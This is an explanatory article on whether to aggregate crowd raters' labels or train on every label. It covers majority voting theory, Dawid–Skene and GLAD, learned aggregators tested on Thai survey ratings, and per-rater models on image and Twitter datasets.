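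On very noisy problems, majority votes work nearly as well as the full set of labels, because few votes have an outcome that is almost certain in advance. Their variance is still modestly higher, by a constant factor. If the features are normal and raters are close to guessing on every item, the formulas give a variance about 1.5 times as high with a majority vote of nine as with all nine labels. With more raters, the ratio approaches 1.57, the same as for splitting a normal variable at its mean. The ratios match because the number of yes answers is approximately normal, and a majority vote splits it in the middle.

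When β exceeds 2, extra raters make the majority-vote classifier less stable. Nearly all the majority votes are then correct, so many different boundaries separate the yes items from the no items almost perfectly. Logistic regression can keep reducing its loss by making the weights larger, and the few items closest to the boundary determine its direction. This instability hurts accuracy less than the table suggests, because if few items lie near the boundary, an error in its direction misclassifies few of them.

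### What no method can recover from the votes

A better algorithm would not remove the gap. Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that uses only the features and the majority votes, even if the method is given the number of raters m and the exact link function. For large n and normal features, the variance of the estimated direction cannot fall faster than 1/√m. Plain logistic regression already achieves this rate, so another method could improve only the constant.

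Calibration is harder still. In the nine-rater example, a developer who knew the number of raters and the link function could correct the model by dividing its weights by 2.7. Without that knowledge, the votes do not determine the correct length of the weight vector, because nine unreliable raters and one reliable rater can produce identical data. Even with it, the estimate of the length becomes less precise as raters are added, with variance growing as √m for m raters. Adding raters makes the majority vote come out the same way almost every time on more items, and the votes on those items give little information about how many raters dissented.

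### When the model is wrong

All of these results assume that the fitted link function matches the one that produced the labels. Suppose instead that raters are tired and guess on one label in five. Even on the most obvious item, 10% of labels are then wrong, but a logistic curve rises towards 100% as the score grows and can't level off at 90%. With all the labels, the variance of the direction is now proportional to

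(average squared link error) + (average rater noise) / m

where the link error is the gap between the fitted probability for an item and the true share of raters who would say yes. Extra raters average out the noise but leave the link error as it was, so the variance stops falling. With majority votes it continues to fall as 1/√m, because a large panel gets an obvious item right whether 90% or 100% of its members do.

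Majority voting can need a great many raters before it becomes more precise than using all the labels. Suppose the tired raters' other answers follow a steep logistic curve, on which 98% are right one standard deviation from the boundary. According to the formulas, the variance with all the labels never falls below about 2.5% of its one-label value, but majority voting becomes more precise only at roughly 300 raters per item. With three or nine raters, using all the labels is still more precise. For the panel sizes in most datasets, this kind of misspecification reduces the advantage of raw labels but doesn't eliminate it.

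That conclusion relies on normal features, or at least on features in which the part that determines the label is independent of the rest. Under this condition, a wrong link function reduces precision but leaves the direction right on average. A follow-up, *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025), shows that without this condition the direction itself can be wrong. For any of the usual convex losses, there are data on which a linear classifier trained on raw labels points almost at right angles to the correct one, however many items it is trained on. A correct linear classifier exists in these cases, and training on majority votes leads to it as the number of raters grows.

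A small example shows how this can happen. Three kinds of item are equally common and have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 3. The shares of raters who would say yes are 99%, 55% and 55%, so the right answer is always yes. The logistic model has to fit these shares with a log-odds that changes at a constant rate as the feature increases:

| Feature value | Raters who would say yes | Model trained on all labels | Vote of nine comes out yes | Model trained on votes |
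|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | 55% | 76% | 62% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% | 62% | 56% |

The near-unanimous first item makes the line so steep that the model trained on all labels gets the third item wrong. Adding more raters would not help, since they would only confirm the shares of 99%, 55% and 55%. Majority voting moves all three shares further from an even split, and the line then stays on the correct side of 50%.

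Cheng and Duchi show that with three or more classes, normally distributed features no longer ensure that training on raw labels gives the right classifier. If raters guess at random within even an arbitrarily small range of scores, training on raw labels can give the wrong classifier even with unlimited items, while majority votes still lead to the right one. The guarantees for majority voting hold as the number of raters per item goes to infinity, and they require that the model can represent the best classifier. Neither condition is safe to assume with five raters and a difficult task.

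Cheng and Duchi find that some aggregation is unavoidable in one case. The task is to rank three or more options from pairwise comparisons, scoring each option by the sum of its shares of the other options' defeats. No convex loss computed on one comparison at a time always leads to the right order. A regression on the observed shares does lead to the right order, provided each item has at least as many comparisons as there are options. These shares are fractions, not majority labels, so the result supports pooling the comparisons but gives no reason to discard the margins.

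### Learning how people label

In the example with three kinds of item, a model with a flexible enough curve would fit 99%, 55% and 55% exactly. Trained on all the labels, it would classify every item correctly and be calibrated. Misspecification is in this sense a lack of model capacity, and Cheng and colleagues show that a model can regain the advantage of raw labels by learning the link function. Their procedure first estimates the direction of the weights from a small part of the data. It then uses the rest to fit an increasing curve that relates scores to labels, and refits the weights to all the labels using that curve. If the estimated curve approaches the true one as the data grow, the variance again falls as 1/m.

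Raters may also have different curves, because some are more reliable than others. The classic way to estimate their reliability is the Dawid–Skene model from the late 1970s. As the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it, each item has a hidden true label, and each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that lists the probability of the rater giving each possible label for each true label. In the simplest version for binary labels, each rater has a single number, the probability of being right.

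An algorithm can estimate the labels and the raters' reliability together. It typically starts with the majority-vote labels and scores each rater by how often they agree with the current labels. It then recalculates the probability of each label, weighting a rater who is right with probability p by log(p/(1 − p)), and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters.

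Dawid–Skene treats all items of a class as equally hard. GLAD, a later model, gives each item an easiness β_i and each rater an ability α_j, and sets the probability of a correct label to

1 / (1 + e^(−α_j β_i))

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness β of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. This β is unrelated to the noise exponent. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) traces the combination of ability and difficulty to the Rasch model, which assumes that the correct answers are known, whereas GLAD has to infer them too.

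*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) shows how much the Dawid–Skene model can improve on a majority vote, and how it can fail. If the model describes the raters correctly, its share of wrong labels falls exponentially as raters are added. The improvement is greatest when most raters are guessing. For example, if 100 of 10,000 raters are experts who are always right and the rest toss a coin, the majority vote is wrong on 16% of items. With only ten experts, it is wrong on 46%. Dawid–Skene can identify the experts because they agree with each other across many items.

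Dawid–Skene can fail when a dataset contains a second, rare type of item. In Gao and Zhou's example, half the raters are right 80% of the time on the common items and guess on the rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Dawid–Skene assigns each rater a single reliability, which mostly reflects the common items, so it labels the rare items largely by the answers of raters who are guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that in a large dataset of this kind, with a probability of at least 30%, the number of errors it makes is at least an eighth of the number of rare items. The error of a plain majority vote falls exponentially with the number of raters, because on every item half of them are right 80% of the time.

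Most uses of these models end with one cleaned label per item. Cheng and colleagues instead train the classifier on every label, using the estimated reliabilities to set the steepness of a separate curve for each rater. If the reliability estimates converge on the true values, the variance again falls as 1/m. A developer can thus allow for bad raters without discarding the size of the majority. But the guarantee has the same weakness that Gao and Zhou found, because if the reliability model misdescribes the raters, its estimates will not converge on anything useful.

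The theory does not show that a large neural network always does better with raw labels, because it lets the number of items grow while the number of features stays fixed. A network with enough parameters can separate its training items perfectly, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations no longer apply in that case. Capacity helps only if there are enough data to learn the labelling process and not merely the labels. The theory also uses the majority vote to represent label cleaning in general, so it remains open whether a more sophisticated way of producing one label per item could match the full set of labels. Cheng and colleagues' tests, on bird photographs and on small images of animals and vehicles, agreed with the main predictions.

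### Mistakes that affect every item alike

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) recommends keeping labels separate when noise is high or raters are few, and aggregating them when noise is low and raters are plentiful. This seems to conflict with the noise exponent, which implies that aggregation does the least harm on noisy problems.

In their model, every item has a true class, and a rater's chance of getting it wrong depends only on that class. An obvious picture of a cat is as likely to receive a wrong label as a blurred one. Wei and colleagues measure error against the true classes and derive an upper bound on it for each method. With the standard loss and two classes, separate labels have the lower bound if

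(noise that the vote removes) / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the probability that the bounds fail, and η expresses how much the extra labels add to the effective size of the dataset. The noise that the vote removes is the share of wrong labels before voting minus the share afterwards:

| Raters | Wrong labels if each rater errs 20% of the time | If each rater errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
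| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% |

A vote among three removes 9.6 percentage points of noise in the first case and 4.8 in the second. When raters are barely better than chance, a small panel removes little noise, so the extra data in the separate labels has less to outweigh, which explains the advice about noise. The condition also depends on the number of items. With 1,000 items and δ at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.039, so separate labels would not meet the condition even in the 40% case. The right-hand side shrinks further as the dataset grows, which favours the vote.

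The advice about the number of raters has weaker support. In Wei and colleagues' formula, η stays at its minimum of 1 for panels of 25 or fewer, whatever the value of δ. The left-hand side is then infinite if the vote removes any noise, so the bound always favours aggregation for panels of the usual size. The case for separate labels with few raters therefore depends on Wei and colleagues' experiments, which gave mixed results. Aggregation tended to do better on two datasets with two classes. They also caution that a comparison of worst-case bounds may not hold in every case.

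The two theories don't contradict each other, because they use "noise" to mean different things. If every rater errs 40% of the time, every item has an expected split of 60–40. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a noisy problem has many items near an even split, alongside others on which raters agree. No logistic curve over normal features produces the same 60–40 split on every item, so no dataset satisfies both sets of assumptions. Both theories favour the majority vote when the fitted model cannot represent the raters' mistakes and each item has a great many labels.

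The overall rate of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether to aggregate labels. Disagreement of 20% might come from careless raters who make mistakes everywhere, or from a minority of borderline items. A majority vote easily corrects the careless mistakes, but on borderline items it hides information that a good model could use. The distribution of splits across items can help distinguish these cases, but only if the separate labels or the tallies have been kept.

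### Two simplifications

The theorems cover unordered labels, mostly with two classes. They compare keeping the size of a majority with discarding it, so they do not show what a classifier would gain from five-point ratings. The loss from coarsening the scale is in addition to the loss from voting.

The more serious simplification is that all raters share one underlying classifier, so they can differ in reliability but not in what they are trying to judge. Suppose that 60% of people are certain that a kind of joke is toxic and 40% are certain that it is not. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a 60–40 split means that the joke lies close to the boundary and that any one person might have answered either way, but in this example it reflects a firm disagreement between two groups. Whether the classifier should predict 60% or the majority label depends on whose judgement it should reproduce, which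 cannot be determined from convergence rates.

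## An experiment on regularised averaging and a learned aggregator

Kagrecha and colleagues measured how many raters from one group a method needs to predict how a second group answers the same question. This avoids the question of whose judgement is correct. They compared regularised averaging with a small neural network on survey questions in Thailand, using scales of two, five and eleven points.

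### The ratings

The experiment needed about forty people to rate every item on a fine scale without seeing each other's answers. None of the existing datasets the team considered met these requirements. Preference datasets for language models had fewer than six raters per item, opinion surveys used four- or five-point scales, and users of the film site MovieLens can see earlier ratings before they give their own.

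The team therefore made a dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote ten questions on each of 301 topics from the website of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The model then scored the questions for clarity, relevance to Thai residents, accuracy and concreteness. The team kept the best 1,000 and repeated 20 of them as a check, making 1,020 items. One item is about how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings, on a scale from −5 (very uncomfortable) through 0 (neutral) to +5 (very comfortable).

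Forty people, mostly students and freelancers, had about a week to answer in Thai. The instructions allowed them to choose 0 for at most a tenth of the items, and the team discarded the answers of one person who exceeded that limit. The other 39 rated every item. The team randomly assigned 20 of them to an input group and 19 to a target group.

The team converted the original eleven-point ratings to two-point and five-point scales instead of asking raters to use shorter scales. For the two-point version, they turned every negative rating into −1 and every positive one into +1, and assigned each 0 to one side at random. For the five-point version, they divided the eleven points into equal fifths, each covering 2.2 of the original points. Some original points therefore fell across two fifths, and the team assigned those ratings at random in proportion to the overlap. An original −3, for example,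 had a 20% chance of becoming the lowest of the five points and an 80% chance of becoming the second lowest.

### The two methods and the loss

The prior for regularised averaging was the target group's average distribution over all 1,020 items. For each number of raters, the team tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and kept the best. This slightly helps averaging because the prior includes the test items, and slightly hurts it because γ cannot fall below 0.1. Neither effect should matter much. With the prior strength of 1.25 used earlier for the chatbot answer, the ideal γ for 18 raters would be 0.065, and using 0.1 instead raises the squared error by about 2%.

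The learned aggregator is a network with two hidden layers. It takes a list of ratings, with each rater always in the same position, and predicts a share for each point of the scale. The team added up these shares from the bottom of the scale to get cumulative shares. Each hidden layer had 25 units for the two-point and five-point scales and 50 for the eleven-point scale.

With 18 raters and five points, such a network has about 1,250 weights, more than the number of items it could learn from. The team used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the items into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four (816 items). To prevent the network from fitting chance patterns, they switched off a random fifth of its units at each training step, penalised large weights and stopped training early.

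To vary the number of raters, the team drew 30 random orders of the input group for tuning and another 30 for evaluation. In each order they used the first two raters, then the first three, and so on up to 18.

They scored both methods with

loss = −1/(M − 1) × Σ [P(y) log Q(y) + (1 − P(y)) log(1 − Q(y))]

where M is the number of points on the scale, P(y) is the share of the target group at or below y, and Q(y) is the predicted share. The sum runs over the points of the scale, although the top point adds nothing because both shares are always 100% there. The team's example is a three-point scale on which everyone gives the highest rating:

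| Predicted shares (lowest, middle, highest) | Ordinary log loss | Loss on cumulative shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 99%, 0.5% | 5.30 | 2.65 |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 5.30 | 4.95 |

Only the cumulative loss distinguishes the near miss from the complete miss, and it is almost twice as large for the complete miss. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* uses a similar loss to train models that predict full distributions of ratings.

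### Savings in raters

The results show how many raters the network needed to predict the target group as well as regularised averaging did:

| Scale | Raters needed to match averaging over 18 | Saving | Saving with losses closer to reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 17 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 points | about 10 | 44% | 29% |
| 11 points | about 8 | 54% | 36% |

A five-point scale gave most of the gain. Going from five points to eleven saved fewer than two more raters out of 18, in line with the diminishing returns that the theory predicts for finer scales.

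Kagrecha and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, but these reflect only the choice and order of the input raters. Every evaluation used the same 39 people and 1,020 items, so the intervals don't show how much the savings would vary with other people or items.

Because reward models usually learn from comparisons, the team also measured both methods' loss on a single number per item, the share of the target group above neutral. One version of this loss leaves out neutral ratings, and the other counts each as half a vote. With both versions, the savings, shown in the last column of the table, were about 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the eleven-point scale. The two-point scale has no neutral ratings, so both versions reduce to the main loss and the saving is also 6%.

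This second comparison shows more clearly what the scale contributes, because the methods predict nearly the same quantity each time and only the detail of the input changes. In the main comparison, a finer scale also makes the task harder, because a two-point scale has one cumulative share to predict and an eleven-point scale has ten. Some of the 44% and 54% may therefore reflect how well the network predicts the spread of opinion, which is useful only to someone who wants to know it.

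The savings of 29% and 36% are close to the theoretical figures for normally distributed ratings and a share near 50%, which are about 30% on a five-point scale and 35% on an eleven-point scale. The match may well be a coincidence, because the theoretical figures leave out raters' habits, which should have increased the savings, and assume an ideal learner, although a network trained on 816 items is not ideal.

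### The cost of training

The network must be trained on ratings from a target group before it can reduce the number of ratings needed. Kagrecha and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 items on a five-point scale. Averaging uses 20 raters per item, or 200,000 ratings. If the network needs 29% fewer raters, it uses about 14 per item, or 140,000 ratings. Training it takes 20 extra raters on each of 1,000 items, which adds 20,000 ratings. The total is 160,000, a fifth less than averaging.

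The extra 20,000 ratings are a fixed cost, and the network saves six ratings on each item. It therefore breaks even at 20,000 / 6, or about 3,333 items:

| Items | Ratings with averaging | Ratings with the network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 | 70% more |
| 3,333 | about 66,700 | about 66,700 | none |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 20% fewer |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,420,000 | 29% fewer |

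The team chose 20 raters per item for polarising questions, but many datasets have only three to five. If a developer would otherwise average five ratings per item, a 29% saving is only about 1.5 ratings per item, and the break-even point rises to about 13,800 items. On a two-point scale with 20 raters, where the saving is 6%, the break-even point is about 18,000 items.

The example also assumes that the same 14 people rate all 10,000 items. The Thai raters had a week for about 1,000, so at that pace the job would take ten weeks. Suppose a developer instead hires ten panels of 14 people and gives each panel 1,000 items. If what the network learns about one panel doesn't apply to the next, each panel needs its own 20,000 training ratings, and the network costs 70% more than averaging. To break even, each panel would have to rate 3,333 items, however large the whole project is.

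A developer could probably train the model with fewer extra ratings by spreading them over more items. The rough rule for weighted sums that gave the break-even points in the theory implies that two extra raters on each of 6,300 items would train the model as well as 20 extra raters on each of 1,000, using 12,600 ratings instead of 20,000. If the extra raters also changed from item to item, the model would learn to predict the wider population, whereas the network in the experiment learned to predict 19 particular people.

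### What the two-point version controls for

The network had several advantages over averaging that have little to do with the rating scale. It could learn from hundreds of earlier items, it received the raters in a fixed order, and it always predicted the same target group. It had the same advantages on the two-point scale, where it gained only 6%, so these advantages alone were not enough to produce the larger savings without finer ratings. The size of the network cannot explain the difference between two and five points either, because the hidden layers were the same size for both, although they were larger for eleven points.

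The two-point version also helps to rule out differences in raters' harshness as the main explanation. If ratings are normal and a fifth of their variance comes from some people always rating lower than others, the input group will by chance be harsher or milder than the target group on every item. A model that has learned this difference can correct for it, and on a fine scale it would need about a third fewer raters than averaging over 18. But harsh raters also give more negative votes, so the same correction would save about 22% on two points. The actual saving was only 6%, so harshness probably explains little of the 44%.

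Reducing ratings to two points also hides how often each person uses the ends of the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which covers ratings of visual appeal, found that the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Someone who answers only −5 and +5 can produce the same binary votes as someone who answers only −1 and +1. On the full scale, a network can learn that a +1 would be unusually lukewarm from the first person but is the most positive answer the second gives.

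The two-point version can't show how much of the saving depends on such habits. A developer could use the network with new raters if it mainly learned how the points of the scale relate to each other, but would have to retrain it whenever the panel changed if it mainly learned the habits of 20 people.

Sorting each item's ratings from lowest to highest before the network receives them would distinguish between these explanations, because sorting hides who gave which rating but keeps every rating. The team did not try this, nor did they train a plain weighted sum of the ratings or the in-between learner from their theoretical argument, which uses only the yes-or-no answers at each cut. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the task needed a neural network.

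Deriving the shorter scales from the same answers keeps the people, questions and opinions identical across the three versions. The random treatment of neutral ratings adds some noise to the two-point version, but each person could choose 0 for at most a tenth of the items, so this noise is unlikely to explain much of the gap. However, people asked for a yes or no may not answer in line with the sign of their eleven-point rating. The experiment measures what a developer loses by coarsening existing ratings, so it can't show whether collecting finer ratings would have been worth the effort.

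The experiment also provides little evidence about the large dataset and large network that the theoretical argument requires. The team tried hidden layers of between 15 and 100 units and stopped enlarging them when the results no longer improved, but they did not report how the saving changes with network size. They also did not vary the number of training items. The network might well do worse than averaging with 200 items, and it might do better than it did here with 10,000, perhaps even on two points.

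The evidence is even less direct for reward modelling, because the items were survey questions rather than pairs of responses and the team trained no reward model. They assume that reward models trained on equally good aggregated ratings will perform equally well on new responses. But a reward model also learns from the text and can make up for imprecise ratings of one response with ratings of similar ones, so some of the aggregator's gain may be redundant. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), which concerns feedback on generated images, found that finer feedback can lead to worse models for the same budget in some settings.

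### A similar test with simulated preferences

Kagrecha and colleagues released their study as a manuscript in July 2025, and no direct replication seems to have followed. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent test in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They used ten language models as judges, each scoring 2,000 chatbot answers on a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The target was an overall score from another language model playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive.

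A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variance in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for the rescaled mean of the judges. A linear regression explained 54.4%, so more than half of the gain did not require a neural network. The network explained 69% when the target was instead the average score of all 14 characters, because an average is easier to predict than the score of one randomly chosen character.

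Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' use of the scale, for example by making them avoid the extremes. The variance explained by the mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators remained fairly stable. This supports the idea that learned aggregation helps by correcting for judges' scoring habits. But the learned aggregators were sensitive to similar distortions in the target scores. When half of the simulated people avoided extreme scores in the training data, the explained variance fell below 40%.

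These results support learned aggregation of fine-grained scores in general, but not the claim that its advantage grows as the scale gets finer, because the experiment did not test a coarser scale. The judges also measured different qualities, so some of the network's gain must come from learning how much each quality matters to the simulated people. There are no such weights to learn when everyone answers the same question.

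### Learning without target ratings

A developer can avoid the cost of a target group by learning about the raters from their answers alone. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning*, proposed such a method a year before the Thai experiment. It trains one model per rater to predict that person's answer from everyone else's, and then gives the rater a weight of

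weight = v × (1 − sum of the coefficients) / (variance of the prediction error)

where v is the variance of the quantity that the raters are estimating, and each coefficient measures how much the prediction changes with another rater's answer. For example, suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are equally accurate, but Ana and Ben read the same newspaper and tend to make the same mistakes. If v is 1, each person's errors have a variance of 1, and Ana's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives:

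| Rater | Sum of the coefficients | Variance of the prediction error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Carla | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.32 |

Ana's answers are easy to predict, but mainly because Ben's resemble them, so hers add little new information. Carla's answers are independent evidence and get almost twice the weight. The weights add up to less than one, which pulls the estimate towards the overall average, much as γ does in regularised averaging.

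In simulations with normally distributed errors, the ideal weights needed about 20 raters to match a plain average of 100. Weights that reflected each rater's accuracy but ignored correlations between raters' errors needed about 70, so most of the reduction came from knowing which raters' errors were correlated. With enough earlier items, the method did as well as the ideal weights. These figures depend on how strongly the simulated raters' errors are correlated, and the team did not test the method on real people. The method also requires continuous estimates, and the team left categorical ratings to later work.

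For the Thai questions, Kagrecha and colleagues conclude that no sophisticated method without target ratings would help on two points, since even their supervised network barely helped. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a network with over 1,000 weights and 816 training items may miss patterns that a simpler model with suitable assumptions would find.

Such methods do help with binary judgements on other tasks. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) combined yes-or-no judgements from up to ten small language models. It did not use the correct answers for training, but it did use 250 labelled examples to choose the settings. The method infers the correct answer partly from the text of each question, and estimates how reliable each judge is. Both it and Dawid–Skene were more accurate than a majority vote on all three tasks.

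Results with human raters are less encouraging. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that a majority vote beat most of the more complex methods on many real datasets, and the best earlier method won by only a small margin. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which the majority vote beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD when there were 10 to 20 fairly good raters. When raters are about equally reliable, weighting them unequally helps little, and estimating the weights adds error.

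For ordered scales, Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, provides the most relevant evidence, although the raters are again language models. AGORA assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that the chance of a judge giving a rating of k or higher is

σ(αθ − β_k)

where α is the judge's reliability and the thresholds β_k describe how the judge uses the scale. A lenient judge has low thresholds, and a judge who rates at random has an α near zero. Like Dawid–Skene, the algorithm alternates between estimating the items and the judges. It also uses the correlations between different aspects of quality, such as coherence and relevance. The table shows the rank correlation of each method's scores with human ratings, averaged over 100 random panels of five judges:

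| Items | Mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 news summaries | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| 1,600 news summaries | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 50 dialogue responses | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| 360 dialogue responses | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| 50 translations | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene was worse than the mean on every task with 50 items, but better with the full datasets. AGORA did best at both sizes. Because it uses the order of the scale, AGORA estimates only five parameters per judge on a five-point scale, compared with 20 for Dawid–Skene. On a two-point scale, both methods estimate two per judge. Ahn proves that, when both models are correct, a version of AGORA with a discrete hidden quality needs as many items as Dawid–Skene on a two-point scale, and almost always fewer on scales of three to ten points. This agrees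 with the Thai result that a better method helps on finer scales, although here both methods are learned.

AGORA also has a break-even point against the mean, but it needs no target ratings, so its only disadvantage is the error in estimating the judges' parameters. The number of items it needs to break even is inversely proportional to the square of the variation in judges' reliability, so doubling that variation cuts the number to a quarter. In simulations where reliability varied by at least 26% of its average, AGORA beat the mean in at least 93% of cases with only 25 items.

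A rank correlation is an easier target than the distribution that Kagrecha and colleagues try to predict. If every judge rates every item, a judge's constant harshness lowers all the scores without changing their order, which may be why modelling the thresholds alone raised AGORA's correlation by at most 0.009 over the mean. A method can rank items well and still give the wrong probabilities. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports that weighted majority votes are poorly calibrated, and that temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a model's overall confidence, does not fix them. A developer who wants to predict what share of people would approve of something therefore still needs some ratings from a larger group, if only to check the predictions.

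## Classifiers trained on every rater's label

A classifier can be trained on every rater's answer or only on the most common one. In theory, training on every answer should make the classifier more accurate and better calibrated, if the classifier's form suits the way people label. Cheng and colleagues tested this on two collections of photographs with human labels and on a third with simulated raters.

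### Tests on photographs

The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, each labeled by 39 online workers. The team condensed an existing image network's output for each photograph into 25 numbers. They fitted one logistic regression to all the labels and another to the majority votes. They varied the number of raters from one to 35 and ran the experiment 100 times, always testing on photographs outside the training set.

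They measured classification error as the share of raters who disagreed with the model's answer. Even a perfect model makes errors on this measure, because when raters split 60–40, at least 40% disagree with any answer. The measure is fair to both methods, since choosing the majority label always gives the lowest error. They measured calibration error as the difference between the log-odds of the model's prediction and the log-odds of the raters' actual share. If 60% of raters see a bunting and the model predicts 75%, the log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, so the error is 0.69.

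Adding raters reduced both models' classification error, but the model trained on all the labels was clearly more accurate and better calibrated. The theory's predictions held with about 97 training photographs and 25 features, which is encouraging because the theory assumes far more items than features.

The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. The team turned its ten classes into ten yes-or-no questions, such as "cat or not". On the full dataset, the two methods performed almost identically. Raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, so a majority vote discarded nothing on those. The team then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of raters agreed. On these, both methods improved with more raters, but training on all the labels improved more than training on the majority vote.

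The near-tie on the full dataset is consistent with the theory. In the theory, majority voting makes the decision boundary least precise on easy problems, but few items in those problems lie close enough to the boundary for the imprecision to matter.

For the third test, the team simulated raters for CIFAR-10, the 60,000-image dataset that CIFAR-10H draws on. A trained network gave each image a probability for every class, and each simulated rater drew a label at random from these probabilities. The team sharpened or flattened the probabilities to make the raters more or less expert. Training on all the labels gave a lower error than training on majority votes or on labels estimated by Dawid–Skene or GLAD. Dawid–Skene and GLAD both beat the majority vote, and they did better still when the classifier was trained on their estimated probabilities instead of only the most likely label.

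The theory did not settle whether a more sophisticated way of cleaning labels could match the full set of labels, and in this test neither Dawid–Skene nor GLAD did. However, the conditions favoured the full set, because the fitted model had exactly the same form as the process that generated the labels, which is never certain with real people. All the raters in a run were also equally reliable, so Dawid–Skene and GLAD had no differences in skill to detect.

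### Three ways to use every label

Cheng and colleagues used the simplest method, repeating each item in the training data once for each of its labels. If three people call a comment toxic and two do not, the training data contains five copies of it, three labeled "toxic" and two labeled "not toxic".

Another option is to show the comment once, with a soft label of 60% toxic. This is equivalent to repetition if every item has the same number of raters. If the numbers differ, repetition gives an item with eight labels eight times the weight of an item with one. Soft labels weight both items equally, although one answer is much less reliable than eight. Both methods need only a tally of the answers for each item, and neither adds parameters to the model.

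The third option is to give each rater a separate part of the model. A shared part turns the text or image into a list of features, and a small part for each rater uses them to predict that person's answer. Training adjusts each rater's part using only the items that person labelled, but adjusts the shared part using everyone's labels. Some models instead learn an embedding for each rater, a short list of numbers that the model receives together with the item.

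*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) compares a small and a large version of this idea, both built on BERT, a language model that represents each text by 768 numbers. The small version learns a bias for each rater and class, which it adds to that class's score on every tweet. Suppose a tweet's scores for three classes are 1, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 42%, 16% and 42%. For a rater with a bias of +1 towards the first class, the scores become 2, 0 and 1, and the probabilities 67%, 9% and 24%. The large version gives each rater a separate set of weights on 256 features, so it can also represent a rater who is strict about insults but lenient about political jokes.

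With the study's 23 raters and three classes, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the data must include | Parameters specific to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item once per label | A tally for each item | 0 |
| Soft label | A tally for each item | 0 |
| Bias for each rater | Who gave each label | 69 |
| Separate output for each rater | Who gave each label, and many labels from each person | 17,733 |

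Even 17,733 parameters are few compared with the roughly 110 million in BERT, but each rater's 771 have to be estimated from that rater's labels alone.

### Moral judgements on Twitter

Ren and colleagues used 35,108 tweets, most of them labelled by three or four of the 23 raters. For each of five moral foundations, such as care or authority, raters had marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Each rater had labelled about 5,600 tweets on average, but the numbers varied widely.

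The team trained three models to predict individual raters' labels on new tweets. One was a standard BERT classifier that uses only the text, and the other two added rater biases or separate rater outputs. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the three classes. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

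| Foundation | Text only | Rater biases | Separate rater outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

Models with more capacity to represent individual raters predicted those raters' answers better. Raters agreed least on authority, loyalty and purity, and Ren and colleagues link the larger gains on these foundations to that disagreement. Purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0) clearly fit this pattern, but loyalty gained only 7.9 points, about the same as care.

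Much of the benefit of the learned biases may come from capturing how often each rater uses each label. Replacing them with figures calculated from these frequencies left the model's performance about the same. The further gain from separate outputs suggests that raters also differ in how they respond to particular kinds of tweet.

The ranking changed when Ren and colleagues tested the models on one aggregated label per tweet. For this comparison, they trained the text-only model directly on aggregated labels. With the other two models, they averaged the predicted probabilities for all 23 raters and chose the most likely class. The text-only and bias models had similar scores, while the model with separate outputs scored substantially lower.

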